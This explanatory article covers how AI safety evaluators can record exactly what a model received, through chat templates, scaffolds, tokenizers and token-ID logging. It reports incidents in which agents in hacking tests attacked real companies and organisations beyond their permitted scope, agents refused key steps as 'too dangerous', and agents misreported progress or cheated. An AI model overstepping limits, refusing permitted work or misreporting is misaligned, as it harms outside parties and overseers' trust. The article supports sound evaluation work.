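# Keeping an exact record of what a model saw during safety testing

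## What a test transcript is and how a model's input is built

In a safety test, an evaluator gives a language model a prepared task and records what it does. A language model is a program trained to continue text. Evaluators check for potential harm, such as whether the model will help someone build a weapon or whether it can break into a computer network. Some tests consist of a single question. In others, the model works for hours as an agent, which means that software runs the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step.

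For each run, the evaluation tool stores a transcript, a readable account of the messages, tool calls and answers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, generates thousands of transcripts in its automated safety tests, many of them dozens of pages long. In October 2025 it published results from a systematic reading of 6,390 transcripts.

### What evaluators read transcripts for

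Two agents with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. UK AISI gives this as one reason to read transcripts as well as count successes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searches transcripts for cheating, and its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes the tools it built to do this.

Refusals are the simplest case. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) examine a hacking test on which models scored lower than expected. In the low-scoring transcripts, agents declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway, which a reader of the scores alone would have mistaken for a lack of skill. A search for words like "sorry" caught a few of these cases but missed others, so the researchers had a second model read whole transcripts and sort them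 into four grades, from an honest attempt to a persistent refusal.

Verdicts like these depend on what the model saw. An agent that declines to delete a file may be overcautious, or it may be obeying a line in its system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an analyst needs the full set of instructions the agent had before calling its shortcut a cheat. Text other than instructions can also matter. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. According to Dubois and colleagues, researchers discovered this only later.

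Two sets of incidents from 2026 show how much the wording of a prompt can matter. In July, during a hacking exercise at UK AISI, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists a faulty task prompt among the causes, because in a number of runs it led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. OpenAI, whose model took part, adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. An agent that improvises where it has no rule needs a different remedy from one that breaks a clear rule. The faulty prompt does not explain every case, since UK AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

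Judging intent is harder still. Also in July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described Claude models attacking real companies during tests. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the internet open. Largely for that reason, it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September, Anthropic had instead concluded that the models had read the evidence around them in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it regretted relying so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. Part of the new evidence came from replays, in which investigators restarted a model partway through a transcript with some of the text changed. When they added a reminder of the task's limits directly before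 the next step, the model usually stopped. Investigators need the model's input exactly as it was at that moment for such a replay to be evidence about the original event.

### One test item in five layers

Several programs handle the text between the evaluator's keyboard and the model. To show what they do, suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a model respects a boundary that gets in the way of its task. The model acts as administrator of an office file server whose disk is full, and the largest files are in a payroll folder it may not touch. It has one tool, which runs a command on the server. The model under test is gpt-oss, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI (2025) has published its input format down to the individual numbers.

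The evaluator starts with a message list, a conversation stored as structured data in which each entry has a role. A "system" entry holds the system prompt: "You look after the office file server. Do not open or change anything in the payroll folder." A "user" entry holds the request: "The disk is full. Free ten gigabytes." The evaluation harness is the software that loads this list, runs the test items, calls the model, stores the log and grades the result.

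The second layer is the list after the agent scaffold has edited it. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and loops that let a model act over many steps, and scaffolds commonly add their own text. Inspect, the British institute's open-source harness, includes a standard one. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* explains that this scaffold combines the evaluator's prompt with a default prompt, which describes the model as "attempting to submit the best possible answer" and asks it to call a submit tool once it has one. The system prompt now contains both the payroll rule and text urging the model to deliver a result, which someone asking later why the model broke the rule would want to know.

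The harness uses the edited list to build an API request, which is the data it sends in one call to the provider (the company or server that runs the model). Besides the messages, the request contains settings, such as how much the model should reason, and a definition of each tool, which gives its name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts. The tool definitions matter to a reader of the transcript because the model receives them as text. For example, if the command tool's description is "runs any command with full administrator rights", that sentence is part of the model's input.

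A model only continues a sequence, so it cannot take in a list with roles. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* puts it, a chat "is still just a sequence of tokens". The provider therefore applies a chat template, a program that turns the message list into the one long sequence the model was trained to read. The resulting text is called the rendered prompt, and for gpt-oss it differs visibly from what the evaluator wrote. It starts with a system message that appears in neither earlier list. This message opens "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", then gives a knowledge cutoff, the current date and a reasoning level. The evaluator's own system prompt moves into a "developer" message, which ranks below the system message when instructions conflict. The tool definitions follow it, rewritten in a notation that resembles the programming language TypeScript. Reserved markers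 called control tokens show where each message starts and stops, and the text ends after the word "assistant", which cues the model to reply. A provider that gets this conversion wrong can degrade the model's output, and OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* says that tool use, at the least, will get worse.

In the last layer, a tokenizer splits the rendered prompt into pieces called tokens and replaces each with its token ID, which is its number in the model's vocabulary. The model receives only these numbers. An ordinary word may become one number or several. In *Tutorial 201*, a guide from Thinking Machines, which offers a model-training service, an eight-word instruction for the Chinese model Qwen3.6 becomes eleven numbers, three of them for "concisely". Control tokens also have IDs. For gpt-oss, 200006 opens a message and 200007 closes it, and the file-server prompt would end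 with 200006 (the opening marker) and 173781 (the word "assistant").

### How the answer travels back

The model also answers in numbers, one at a time. For the file-server item, it might first produce reasoning, which is text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. It might then produce a tool call, with a header that names the command tool, a short block of arguments and, at the end, token 200012. In the format OpenAI describes, this token is the signal to stop generating and run the tool.

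Software then has to convert the token IDs back into a form the harness can use. The renderers library from Prime Intellect, an AI company, splits them into content, reasoning and tool calls. Thinking Machines gives an example in which eleven token IDs become one message containing a sentence about DNA repair. The closing marker is removed, and a separate label records whether the reply ended cleanly or was malformed. Thinking Machines' *Rendering* distinguishes the model, which maps tokens to tokens, from the renderer, which allows both input and output to be handled as messages.

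The scaffold now runs the command on the server and adds the output to the list as a new message with the role "tool". It then edits the list again and sends another request, which is rendered as a new prompt and converted into a new sequence of numbers. A run with forty rounds of tool use therefore has at least forty inputs. The verdict depends on the input the model had when it opened the payroll folder, and that input may look quite unlike the prompt the evaluator wrote at the start.

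Most of what a reader sees in a transcript comes from the second and third layers of this chain. For each model call, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* specifies a log entry for these layers, with the input as a list of messages, the available tools, the settings and the output, plus a separate field for the raw API call, which can be empty. When the evaluator rents the model from a provider, the provider's computers produce the rendered prompt and the token IDs.

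### What counts as an exact record

An exact record lets a person rebuild, without guessing, the token sequence the model received at each call. Stored token IDs are enough on their own. A stored rendered prompt is enough if the exact tokenizer and its settings are also recorded. A person with only the API request also needs the chat template and everything the provider added, including the date on its server at the time. The evaluator's original message list leaves the most to reconstruct because it lacks the scaffold's edits and all tool results. In practice, different parties hold these pieces because the benchmark, scaffold and provider each supply part of the input, as Kirgis and colleagues observe.

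A transcript can fall short of this standard by omitting something the model saw. For example, a log that holds only the messages the harness sent would lack the identity and date lines in the gpt-oss system message. Thinking Machines shows a similar case, in which a sentence introducing the model as Kimi, made by Moonshot AI, appears before a conversation that consisted only of "Hello!". Omitting lines like these is probably harmless in most tests. Omitting an instruction is more serious, because the instruction may have permitted an act that the reader takes for a violation, or forbidden help that the reader expected.

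The opposite error occurs when the log shows something the model did not see. Suppose that in the file-server test the model works out in its reasoning, from names and dates, that a folder called "old" contains a copy of the payroll data. It reports that the disk has space again, and the turn ends. The user then asks it to clear out "old", and it does. The transcript looks like a knowing breach. But OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* instructs developers to drop earlier reasoning from the input once the model has given a final answer. If the provider followed that instruction, the model's conclusion about the folder was no longer in its input when it deleted the folder, although the file listing may still have been. Reasoning that leads up to a tool call stays in the input until the next final answer, so the same transcript can contain both reasoning that was kept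 and reasoning that was dropped, without marking which is which.

The log may also show the right content in a different form from the one the model received. For example, a harness stores a tool definition as structured data, but gpt-oss receives it as lines that look like program code. The model's own output can also change when it becomes part of the next input. A finished gpt-oss answer ends in token 200002, and OpenAI tells developers to replace that token with 200007 when they add the answer to the history for the next turn. When software parses a reply and tokenizes it again, it usually gets the same tokens back, but Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* warns that sometimes it does not. These differences seldom matter to a person judging a refusal, but they matter more to someone who wants to replay the run, because the replay then starts from a sequence the model never received.

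An exact record of the input cannot remove two other sources of error, faulty grading and chance. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in a customer-service test, including answer keys that contradicted the written policy, and an exact record would not have corrected any of the scores. Chance matters because models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same input can lead to different behaviour on a second run. In one incident that Anthropic investigated, the model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When investigators ran it again from points in the same transcript, it continued attacking in most of the new runs.

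## How chat templates turn messages into one string

Developers of open models usually publish the chat template with the model, in a configuration file. Most templates are short programs in Jinja, a language for generating text that combines fixed passages with conditions and loops. Since the file is public, anyone can work out what string a given list of messages will produce. Users often can't do this for models they can only access through a developer's service. OpenAI documented its ChatML format in March 2023 but stopped documenting changes five months later. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss format in 2025, Anthropic and other leading developers still had not disclosed theirs, according to the newsletter Asimov's Addendum. By then, many open models used variations of ChatML.

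### One request in two formats

In a variant of the file-server test, the evaluator leaves out the system prompt to find out whether the model stays away from the payroll folder without being told. The API request then contains a single message, from the user ("The disk is full. Free ten gigabytes."), and the definition of the command tool. The chat templates for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, two open model families from 2024, turn this request into quite different prompts.

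The complete Qwen2.5 template appears in Hugging Face's *Update tokenizer_config.json to match Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, a proposed correction to another copy of the file. The template first checks whether the request contains tools. Here it does, so the template writes a marker that opens a message, the word "system" and a line break. If the first message in the list is a system message, the template then copies its text. Otherwise it writes "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Below this it adds a section headed "Tools", which contains the definition of each tool and instructions for writing a call. It then writes a marker that ends the message.

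Next, a loop wraps each remaining message in the same way: opening marker, role, line break, text, closing marker. If the add_generation_prompt switch is on, the template ends with another opening marker, "assistant" and a line break, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without this ending, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The template in the Hugging Face version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct does the same job with other markers and in another order.

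| Part of the prompt | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Very beginning | Nothing | A start-of-text marker |
| Opening of each message | One marker, the role, a line break | The role between two markers, an empty line |
| System message, though the evaluator wrote none | The sentence about Qwen, then the tool section | "Environment: ipython", a knowledge cutoff and a date |
| Tool definition | In the system message, on one line | In the user message, before the request, over many lines |
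| The request itself | As typed | Without spaces or line breaks at either end |
| End of each message | A closing marker and a line break | An end-of-turn marker |
| Last piece before the model writes | Opening marker, "assistant", a line break | "assistant" between two markers, an empty line |

Some of these differences are only punctuation, but others could affect the model's behaviour. With Llama 3.1, the user message now starts with a passage asking the model to "please respond with a JSON for a function call" before it mentions the full disk. JSON is a common notation for structured data. In a test of whether a model will decline a task, this passage adds an instruction to act that the evaluator did not write. *Llama 3.1*, Meta's guide to the format, explains that the definitions go into the user message because Meta trained the model that way.

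According to Meta's guide, the line "Environment: ipython" switches on a mode in which the model can write Python code for other software to run. The guide's example of a custom tool in JSON leaves the line out, but the published template adds it whenever a request contains any tool. An evaluator who offers a single command tool therefore also tells the model that it is in a Python environment.

The formats differ more once the model starts using tools. A transcript labels the output of a command "tool". Llama 3.1 receives it under the label "ipython", while the Qwen2.5 template puts it in a message labelled "user", between tags that identify it as a tool response. The Llama template also converts plain text from a tool into a JSON string, so a forty-line file listing arrives as a single line in quotation marks, with the characters `\n` in place of each line break.

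The Llama 3.1 template can lose text. When a model writes a sentence and calls a tool in the same message, this template keeps only the call, while the Qwen2.5 template keeps both. For example, if a model writes "I will leave the payroll folder alone" and runs its first command in the same message, the sentence stays in the transcript but is missing from the model's input at every later step.

### System prompts that nobody wrote

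The log of the file-server run contains no system message, so the evaluator would report in good faith that there was no system prompt. But Qwen2.5's chat template added one. Its second sentence, "You are a helpful assistant", is not obviously neutral in a test of how readily a model helps with something it should refuse.

Qwen2.5's template also treats a missing system message and an empty one differently. If the evaluator sends an empty system message, the template uses it instead of inserting the default. With Llama 3.1, a missing system message and an empty one produce the same input. Qwen3, the next generation after Qwen2.5, has no default system message, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* points out. Comparing refusals by Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 "without a system prompt" therefore changes both the model and the prompt.

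Llama 3.1's chat template keeps its default text even when the evaluator supplies a system prompt. It writes "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and "Today Date: 26 Jul 2024" into every prompt, before any system prompt. The caller can supply a different date as a setting, but removing the lines requires editing the template or the finished text.

An update to the template added these lines. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin showed this by comparing prompts from before and after the update, and another user complained that the unannounced prefix was "causing us massive headaches". In a second thread, *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, rstaruch asked whether the lines were intended, and a member of Meta's Llama team confirmed that they were. A user of the 70-billion-parameter model traced the lines to a change that was supposed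 to be about tool use and went back to the earlier version.

A later version of the template, with a copy hosted on Hugging Face, takes the date from the computer's clock, or uses 26 July 2024 if it cannot. For example, *Yet Another Way to Play with LLM; Chat Template* shows a Llama 3.2 prompt dated 25 August 2025. The model's output can therefore depend on the day of the test, an effect that chrisjcundy called non-intuitive in *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?*.

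Neither solution suits a safety test very well. The fixed date puts the evaluator's files, dated 2026, two years in the model's future, which might lead it to suspect an artificial setup. If the template uses the live date instead, a replay the next day starts from a different prompt. The message list contains no date in either case.

### When the harness leaves the template out

People who run an open model themselves can also send it text with no template applied. In the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks, the template is an option that the evaluator switches on. Developers began adding this option in early 2024, and Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) describes an early trial. Seven chat models were tested with and without their templates on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a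 minimum number of words. All seven scored higher with the template. Zephyr-7b-beta gained the most, with a reported increase of 39 percent. IFEval measures how well models follow instructions in a chat setting, where a template should help most, and the article cautions that other benchmarks may not show the same gain. The effect of a wrong template on safety scores needs to be measured separately.

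Besides adding markers, turning on the chat template option removes the space the program would otherwise put between question and answer, according to the LM Evaluation Harness documentation. Worked examples, which normally stand in one block before the question, become separate earlier turns, so the model appears to have answered them itself. Another setting writes the beginning of the answer, such as "The answer is: ", after the marker that opens the model's turn. Knowing which benchmark and harness were used is therefore not enough to determine what the model received.

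### Kimi K2 on vLLM

In the cases so far, the template worked as written. With Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the template and the serving software did not fit together. A developer wanted to run the model on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, and match the results of Moonshot's own paid service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes the comparison, which used 4,000 requests that Moonshot had published for checking other providers. On the official service, the model made 1,286 tool calls, and every one matched the definition of its tool. On vLLM it made 248, of which 218 were valid.

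Most of the missing calls occurred because the prompt ended directly after the user's message, without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation in plain text. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the settings that a model's template function declares by name. Kimi's function accepted add_generation_prompt, the setting that adds the marker, through a catch-all for undeclared settings, so vLLM discarded it without reporting an error. The developer found this by applying the template separately and sending the finished text through a lower-level interface, which eliminated most of the failures. Moonshot then declared the setting by name.

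A smaller group of errors remained in conversations where the model had earlier called a tool without writing any text. vLLM converted the empty text into its standard internal form, a list with one empty item. Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it printed the list into the prompt as `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`. In the model's input, the assistant appeared to have written this code fragment just before calling the tool. Moonshot changed the template to handle both text and lists.

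The third fault concerned tool-call IDs. For Kimi K2, these should have the form "functions.search:2", with the tool's name between a full stop and a colon. When earlier calls in the conversation came from another system and had IDs like "search:0", the model sometimes imitated them. Because the imitated IDs had no full stop, vLLM discarded the whole call, even if the rest was correct. Moonshot's service avoids the problem by renaming all earlier IDs before the model receives them. This is a sensible repair, but a transcript from the official service can then show IDs that were never in the model's input.

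After the fixes, the model made roughly 1,000 valid calls. The post reports 1,007 valid calls and 318 errors in its results table, but 971 and 316 in its text. The totals differ, so the figures probably come from two runs. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools, such as an image generator, that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available in the current request. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model's choice of tokens so that it can name only available tools. The official score of zero errors is therefore partly due to the Enforcer. A safety evaluator could not use that service to find out whether a model tries to call tools it was not given.

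The message list looked correct throughout. A log of the first run would have shown proper requests and tool definitions, followed by answers that were nearly always in prose. A reader might have concluded that Kimi K2 was bad at using tools or reluctant to use them. In the file-server test, the same fault could look like good behaviour, since a model that issues no commands never opens the payroll folder. Only the rendered prompt would have exposed the first two faults, and the post recommends checking the token IDs for subtler ones.

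An earlier fault was in the template alone. As first published, the template left out all previous tool calls, so at each step the model had no record of what it had already done. Someone replied in Hugging Face's *Update tokenizer_config.json* thread, "We forgot to put that in chat template." One user reported in the same thread that, after fixing the template, the model's score on an airline customer-service test rose from 14 to 50 percent.

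A public template can work and still not reproduce the official input. In *Token count differences between hf transformers and Moonshot AI API*, a user applied the public template to a request for a later K2 version and counted 391 tokens, but Moonshot's service reported 335. Moonshot explained that its service writes tool descriptions in a more compact notation resembling TypeScript, and that the conversion was too complex for the template. An investigator who applied the public template to the complete API request would therefore rebuild the wrong prompt.

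### Versions and switches

Developers correct templates after release, so a model's name does not identify its template. Moonshot AI changed Kimi K2's template and default system prompt again on 18 July 2025, according to the changelog in the model's description. *fix-default-system-prompt*, by the Moonshot developer bigmoyan, corrected a fault that left the default prompt out of conversations without earlier messages. Moonshot removed the default prompt from the model's successor, Kimi K2.5, on 29 January 2026 because it "might cause confusion to users and unexpected behaviours", according to a copy of the model's description in Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5*. If one evaluator tested K2.5 before that date and another tested it afterwards, each with the template then current and no system message, the model would have received different inputs even though their message lists looked identical.

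Copies of a model can have different templates from the original. The Qwen2.5 correction mentioned earlier concerns a copy whose example tool call has two pairs of curly braces instead of one, so the prompt showed the model invalid JSON. Such errors are fairly common in GGUF files, a compressed format third parties use to republish models for ordinary computers. PyPI's *ggufdoctor*, a program that checks the templates in these files, comes with a September 2026 survey of 400 heavily downloaded repositories. It could compare the template with the original model's for 185 of them, and 26 of those (14 percent) produced a different prompt for at least one test conversation. Twenty of the 26 differed when tools were involved. Four, including Qwen's own release, differed only then, so trying them in ordinary chat would not have revealed the difference.

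The finished prompt also depends on settings that the caller passes to the template separately from the messages. Kimi K2.5 has a "thinking" setting that can turn reasoning off, according to the copy of its documentation at FriendliAI, a hosting company. In other models, such settings insert text. In a copy of DeepSeek V4's prompt program on Hugging Face, the maximum-effort setting adds text that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." A reader judging whether the model took an illegitimate shortcut would want to know that its prompt contained those words. Depending on a setting, templates may also remove old reasoning from the conversation.

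Another switch controls how the template handles a list that ends with an assistant message. Normally the template closes that message and opens a new turn. With the switch on, it leaves the message open, so the model continues text that someone else wrote. Evaluators use this to test whether a model will continue a harmful answer that has been started for it. One of Hugging Face's standard tools turns the switch on automatically when the list ends with an assistant message. Providers of the same model can also handle such messages differently. *Partial Mode Support*, by bibibi12345, notes that Moonshot's service can continue a partial answer from Kimi K3, its model of July 2026, whereas the published code treats the same message as finished.

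### Kimi K3: a program that writes tokens directly

For Kimi K3, Moonshot published a Python program instead of a Jinja template, and the program builds the sequence of token IDs itself, as vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* explains. A Jinja template first joins the markers and the users' words into one string, which the tokenizer then converts to token IDs. If a user's message or a file contains the same characters as a marker, the string no longer shows which markers came from the template. Kimi K3's program converts the pieces separately, giving the markers their reserved token IDs (163587, for example, opens an element of the prompt) and encoding everything from users and tools as ordinary text, even where the characters are the same. According to a post on Hugging Face, user text therefore cannot forge the boundary of a turn this way.

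A saved rendered prompt may not be enough to recover Kimi K3's token IDs, even with the exact tokenizer. According to a note in vLLM's source code, it has to tokenize immediately, because tokenizing the finished string later would lose the difference between markers and ordinary text. The evaluator therefore needs to save either the token IDs or the request together with the exact version of the program and its settings.

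Kimi K3 has no official Jinja template, so other people quickly wrote substitutes for software that can read only Jinja. Unsloth, which republishes models in adapted form, had one within hours. The developer of ChatLint, a tool for testing templates, compared Unsloth's template with the official program on 2,000 conversations and posted the result on Hugging Face. The two produced identical output for 419 of the 824 conversations without tools and for none of the 1,176 with tools.

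Part of that gap comes from key order and spacing in the tool definitions, which Unsloth had described as cosmetic. A more serious difference was that Unsloth's version could put the wrong labels on tool results. Suppose the model requests the weather and the time at once, and the time arrives first. The official program matches each result to its call and puts the results in the order of the calls. Unsloth's version put the labels in that order but left the results in the order they arrived, so the model received "14:00" as the weather. The transcript would still show both results correctly, because each carries the ID of its call, and a strange remark about the weather would look like the model's own mistake.

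ChatLint's developer also wrote a closer substitute and offered it to Moonshot on Hugging Face. It matched the official program in all 24,000 randomly generated conversations, with one documented exception for tool arguments that arrive as text. Another user then found that it failed in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, when a tool result followed a call. One of its variables had the same name as a built-in function in llama.cpp's template engine, and renaming the variable fixed the problem. Anyone who records a template therefore also needs to record which engine ran it.

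The same comparison showed two peculiarities in Moonshot's program. If the caller sets no reasoning effort, the program uses the highest level. It also lists "medium" to the model as a supported level, but rejects that value when a caller requests it.

The program also skips any message whose role it does not support, without raising an error, which could determine the verdict of a safety test. One unsupported role is "developer", which OpenAI now prefers to "system" in its interface. Suppose an evaluator moves the file-server test from gpt-oss to Kimi K3 and puts the payroll rule in a developer message. Unless the serving software first changes the role, the rule will appear in the transcript but never reach the model.

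## How text becomes tokens and back

Encoding turns the rendered prompt into token IDs, and decoding turns IDs back into text. Most models use byte-pair encoding. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains how developers build such a tokenizer. They split a large collection of text into bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and then repeatedly join the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. To encode a new text, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order, so a given text always produces the same tokens. In an example from Hugging Face, Qwen2.5's tokenizer encodes "What's 2+2?" as 3838, 594, 220, 17, 10, 17 and 30, where 17 is the ID for the digit 2.

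Software decodes token IDs by looking up the text of each one and joining the pieces in order. Different sequences of IDs can produce the same text, because small pieces stay in the vocabulary after developers have combined them into larger ones. For example, "The" is a single token in Qwen2.5's vocabulary, but "T" and "he" are tokens too (Dong and Qin, 2026, *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*).

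LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind*, a post about training agents, shows the consequence with made-up token IDs. Suppose "Hel" is token 3, "lo" is token 7 and "Hello" is token 4. A model that produces 3 and 7 has written "Hello", but software that encodes the text again gets 4. Encoding a text and then decoding it returns the original text, at least if the decoder does not tidy up spaces, but decoding a token sequence and then encoding the result can return different tokens. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* and NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* give more examples, in which the number of tokens may stay the same.

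| Tokens the model produced | Text in the log | Tokens after encoding the text again | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hel + lo (3, 7) | Hello | Hello (4) | LMSYS |
| H + AVING | HAVING | HAV + ING | vLLM |
| Ski + nny | Skinny | Skinny, or Skin + ny | NVIDIA |

Developers train models mainly on text split into tokens in the standard way, but a model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability. Because it usually chooses each token partly at random, it sometimes begins a word with an unusual token and then finishes the word correctly.

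### When the model reads its own words

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "having" across two calls. In the first call, the model produces the word as two tokens, "h" and "aving". When the server encodes the updated conversation for the next call, the model may receive the word as "hav" and "ing" instead. This change is called retokenization drift. A text log cannot show it because the log contains "having" both times.

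If the server encodes the whole conversation again for every call, an investigator can still rebuild the input from the rendered prompt, the tokenizer and its settings. But the token IDs the model produced are lost, and they matter if a replay starts in the middle of an answer. In the original run, the model was continuing from "h" and "aving", but a replay built from the log has it continue from "hav" and "ing".

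Other servers keep the original tokens. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system whose server saves the prompt and output token IDs after every call and builds the next prompt from them. NVIDIA's correction also restores the original IDs before the model processes the new prompt. The model then receives the same tokens it produced, but an investigator who encodes the log may get a sequence the model never received. Two runs can therefore have identical transcripts, and even identical rendered prompts, but different input tokens.

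Joining the saved outputs together does not solve the problem either. Two training systems, AReaL and verl Uni-Agent, replace the re-encoded words in their records with the tokens the model originally produced, a practice He and colleagues criticise. This makes the record continuous, but the model based its next answer on the re-encoded version. Even servers that keep the original tokens sometimes have to edit them. GLM-4.7, a Chinese open model, ends its turn with a marker that also opens the next message. LMSYS explains that if the harness then adds a message whose role doesn't match the marker, Miles overwrites the marker.

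Tokens can also differ where two pieces of text meet. Dong and Qin took 1,301 solutions to school maths problems in which a calculator fills in results, and encoded each solution both as a whole and piece by piece. The tokens differed at 19 of 8,564 boundaries. In each case, an equals sign written by the model had merged with a full stop or minus sign at the start of the calculator's result. This is rare, but it means that an investigator who has the text of every message also needs to know which pieces the server encoded together to be sure of the tokens.

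### Control tokens and text that looks like them

In a log, a control token looks the same as ordinary text that spells it out. Kimi K3's program keeps the two apart, but with other models, each has been mistaken for the other.

Three of the 6,144 answers that Dong and Qin sampled from Llama 3.1 used ordinary tokens to spell out a control token, such as the one that closes a message header. When the researchers decoded and re-encoded these answers, the tokenizer turned the spelled-out characters into the real control token. In a conversation, the model could then receive a structural marker in place of the text it had written.

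The opposite error, encoding a control token as ordinary text, distorted a test of gpt-oss-120b. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects. It solved 42 percent, compared with the 62 percent OpenAI had published. In some runs, a control token ended up in the wrong place and the server treated it as part of a tool's name. The harness had no tool with that name, so it rejected the call. When the harness sent the conversation back, the server encoded the control token's characters as ordinary text, so the mangled call stayed in the model's input.

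In one run, the model called a tool to read about forty lines of a file, but the harness rejected the mangled call. The model responded as if it had used the tool wrongly. A second attempt also failed, and the model searched for something else, so it never read those lines at that stage. A person reading the transcript would see an agent that invents tools and gives up on a sensible plan. After the researchers made the server report such errors and the harness retry the calls, the score rose to 64.64 percent. The increase came from repairing the calls, so it does not measure the effect of the token change alone.

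Gupta and colleagues noticed the fault from a drop in the server's cache reuse. A server normally reuses its earlier work when a new prompt begins with the same tokens as the last one. In the faulty runs, this reuse sometimes fell to zero in the middle of a task, a sign that the returning history no longer matched what the server had stored. An evaluator who logs cache use can look for the same drop, although a deliberate change to the history will also cause it.

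A smaller loss of information can occur when an answer stops at its length limit. Some characters consist of several bytes, and the limit can fall between them. Decoders print a standard replacement character for the incomplete character, whichever bytes it contained. Dong and Qin found three such answers, and only comparing the bytes could reveal the difference.

### Servers that return the token IDs

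An evaluator who runs an open model on vLLM 0.10.2 or later can get the token IDs directly by turning on `return_token_ids`, an option vLLM's developers added with Microsoft's Agent Lightning team. Each response then includes the usual text, a `prompt_token_ids` list with the complete input after the chat template is applied, and a `token_ids` list with the model's output. The input list would include Qwen2.5's default system prompt, for instance, and would have shown that the marker was missing in the Kimi K2 case.

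The harness must request and save both lists for every call. It must also record which tokenizer was used, since the same ID stands for different text in another model's vocabulary. Microsoft's *Serving LLMs under Agent-lightning* describes a system that stores the chat messages alongside the IDs, partly for this reason.

Evaluators have had much less information about tokens from the main commercial models. According to Microsoft's guide, written after vLLM introduced its option, OpenAI's public service provides token counts and probabilities but no token IDs. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini and Claude in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*. The three providers' services returned the text and the number of tokens, but not how the model had split the text. *Polar* (2026), a paper on a training system, still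 treats this as a general obstacle because providers may return text or structured tool calls instead of IDs. According to Hugging Face, some services also accept only messages. An evaluator with the original IDs could not send them back to those services for a replay.

Some services do work with token IDs. Microsoft mentions that Tinker, the training service from Thinking Machines, saves the IDs a model generates. Providers can add or remove such features at any time, so an evaluator should check the current documentation before a test and record what the service returned.

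Token counts can reveal some cases of drift. Chatzi and colleagues had Qwen2.5 translate a sentence about a Brazilian river into German many times. Two translations had identical text, but one had 26 tokens and the other 28 because the model had split the words for "southeastern" and "Brazil" differently. With GPT-5 mini, they found such pairs for at least 7 percent of prompts in Turkish and Swahili, so drift is not confined to small open models. But a count cannot detect a case like "HAVING", where both versions have two tokens.

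### How often the tokens change

Dong and Qin measured drift in four open models. For each model, they sampled 2,048 short answers in each of three settings: additions, school maths problems with a chat template, and school maths problems without one. They decoded and re-encoded every answer. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 4.1 percent of the maths answers changed without the template and 5.2 percent with it. In every other combination of model and setting, at most 0.39 percent of answers changed. An affected answer differed in 2.6 tokens on average, and no setting had more than 0.08 percent of its tokens affected. Of the 274 places where the tokens differed, 65 kept the same number of tokens, so comparing token counts would have missed roughly a quarter of them.

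Chatzi and colleagues found much higher rates in German, where 5 to 29 percent of outputs from two open models, Llama and Qwen, contained a non-standard split, depending on the model and task. Language probably explains part of the gap, as the researchers saw more variation in less widely used languages, but the models and tasks also differed. An evaluator who tests refusals in several languages should therefore expect more drift in some of them than the English figures suggest.

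The share of affected answers also grows as answers get longer. Chatzi and colleagues prove that with the common types of tokenizer, a sequence that has departed from the standard split can never return to it. Unusual splits seem to encourage further unusual splits, according to preliminary experiments in *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda on an online forum. Dong and Qin's answers had at most 200 tokens, whereas an agent may write many thousands in one run.

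When He and colleagues trained a coding agent, only 36 percent of its runs formed one continuous token sequence, in which each input began with exactly the previous input and output. Drift was one reason for the breaks, but templates that remove markers and harnesses that shorten the conversation also cause them, so the figure does not measure how often drift is responsible.

### How much behaviour changes

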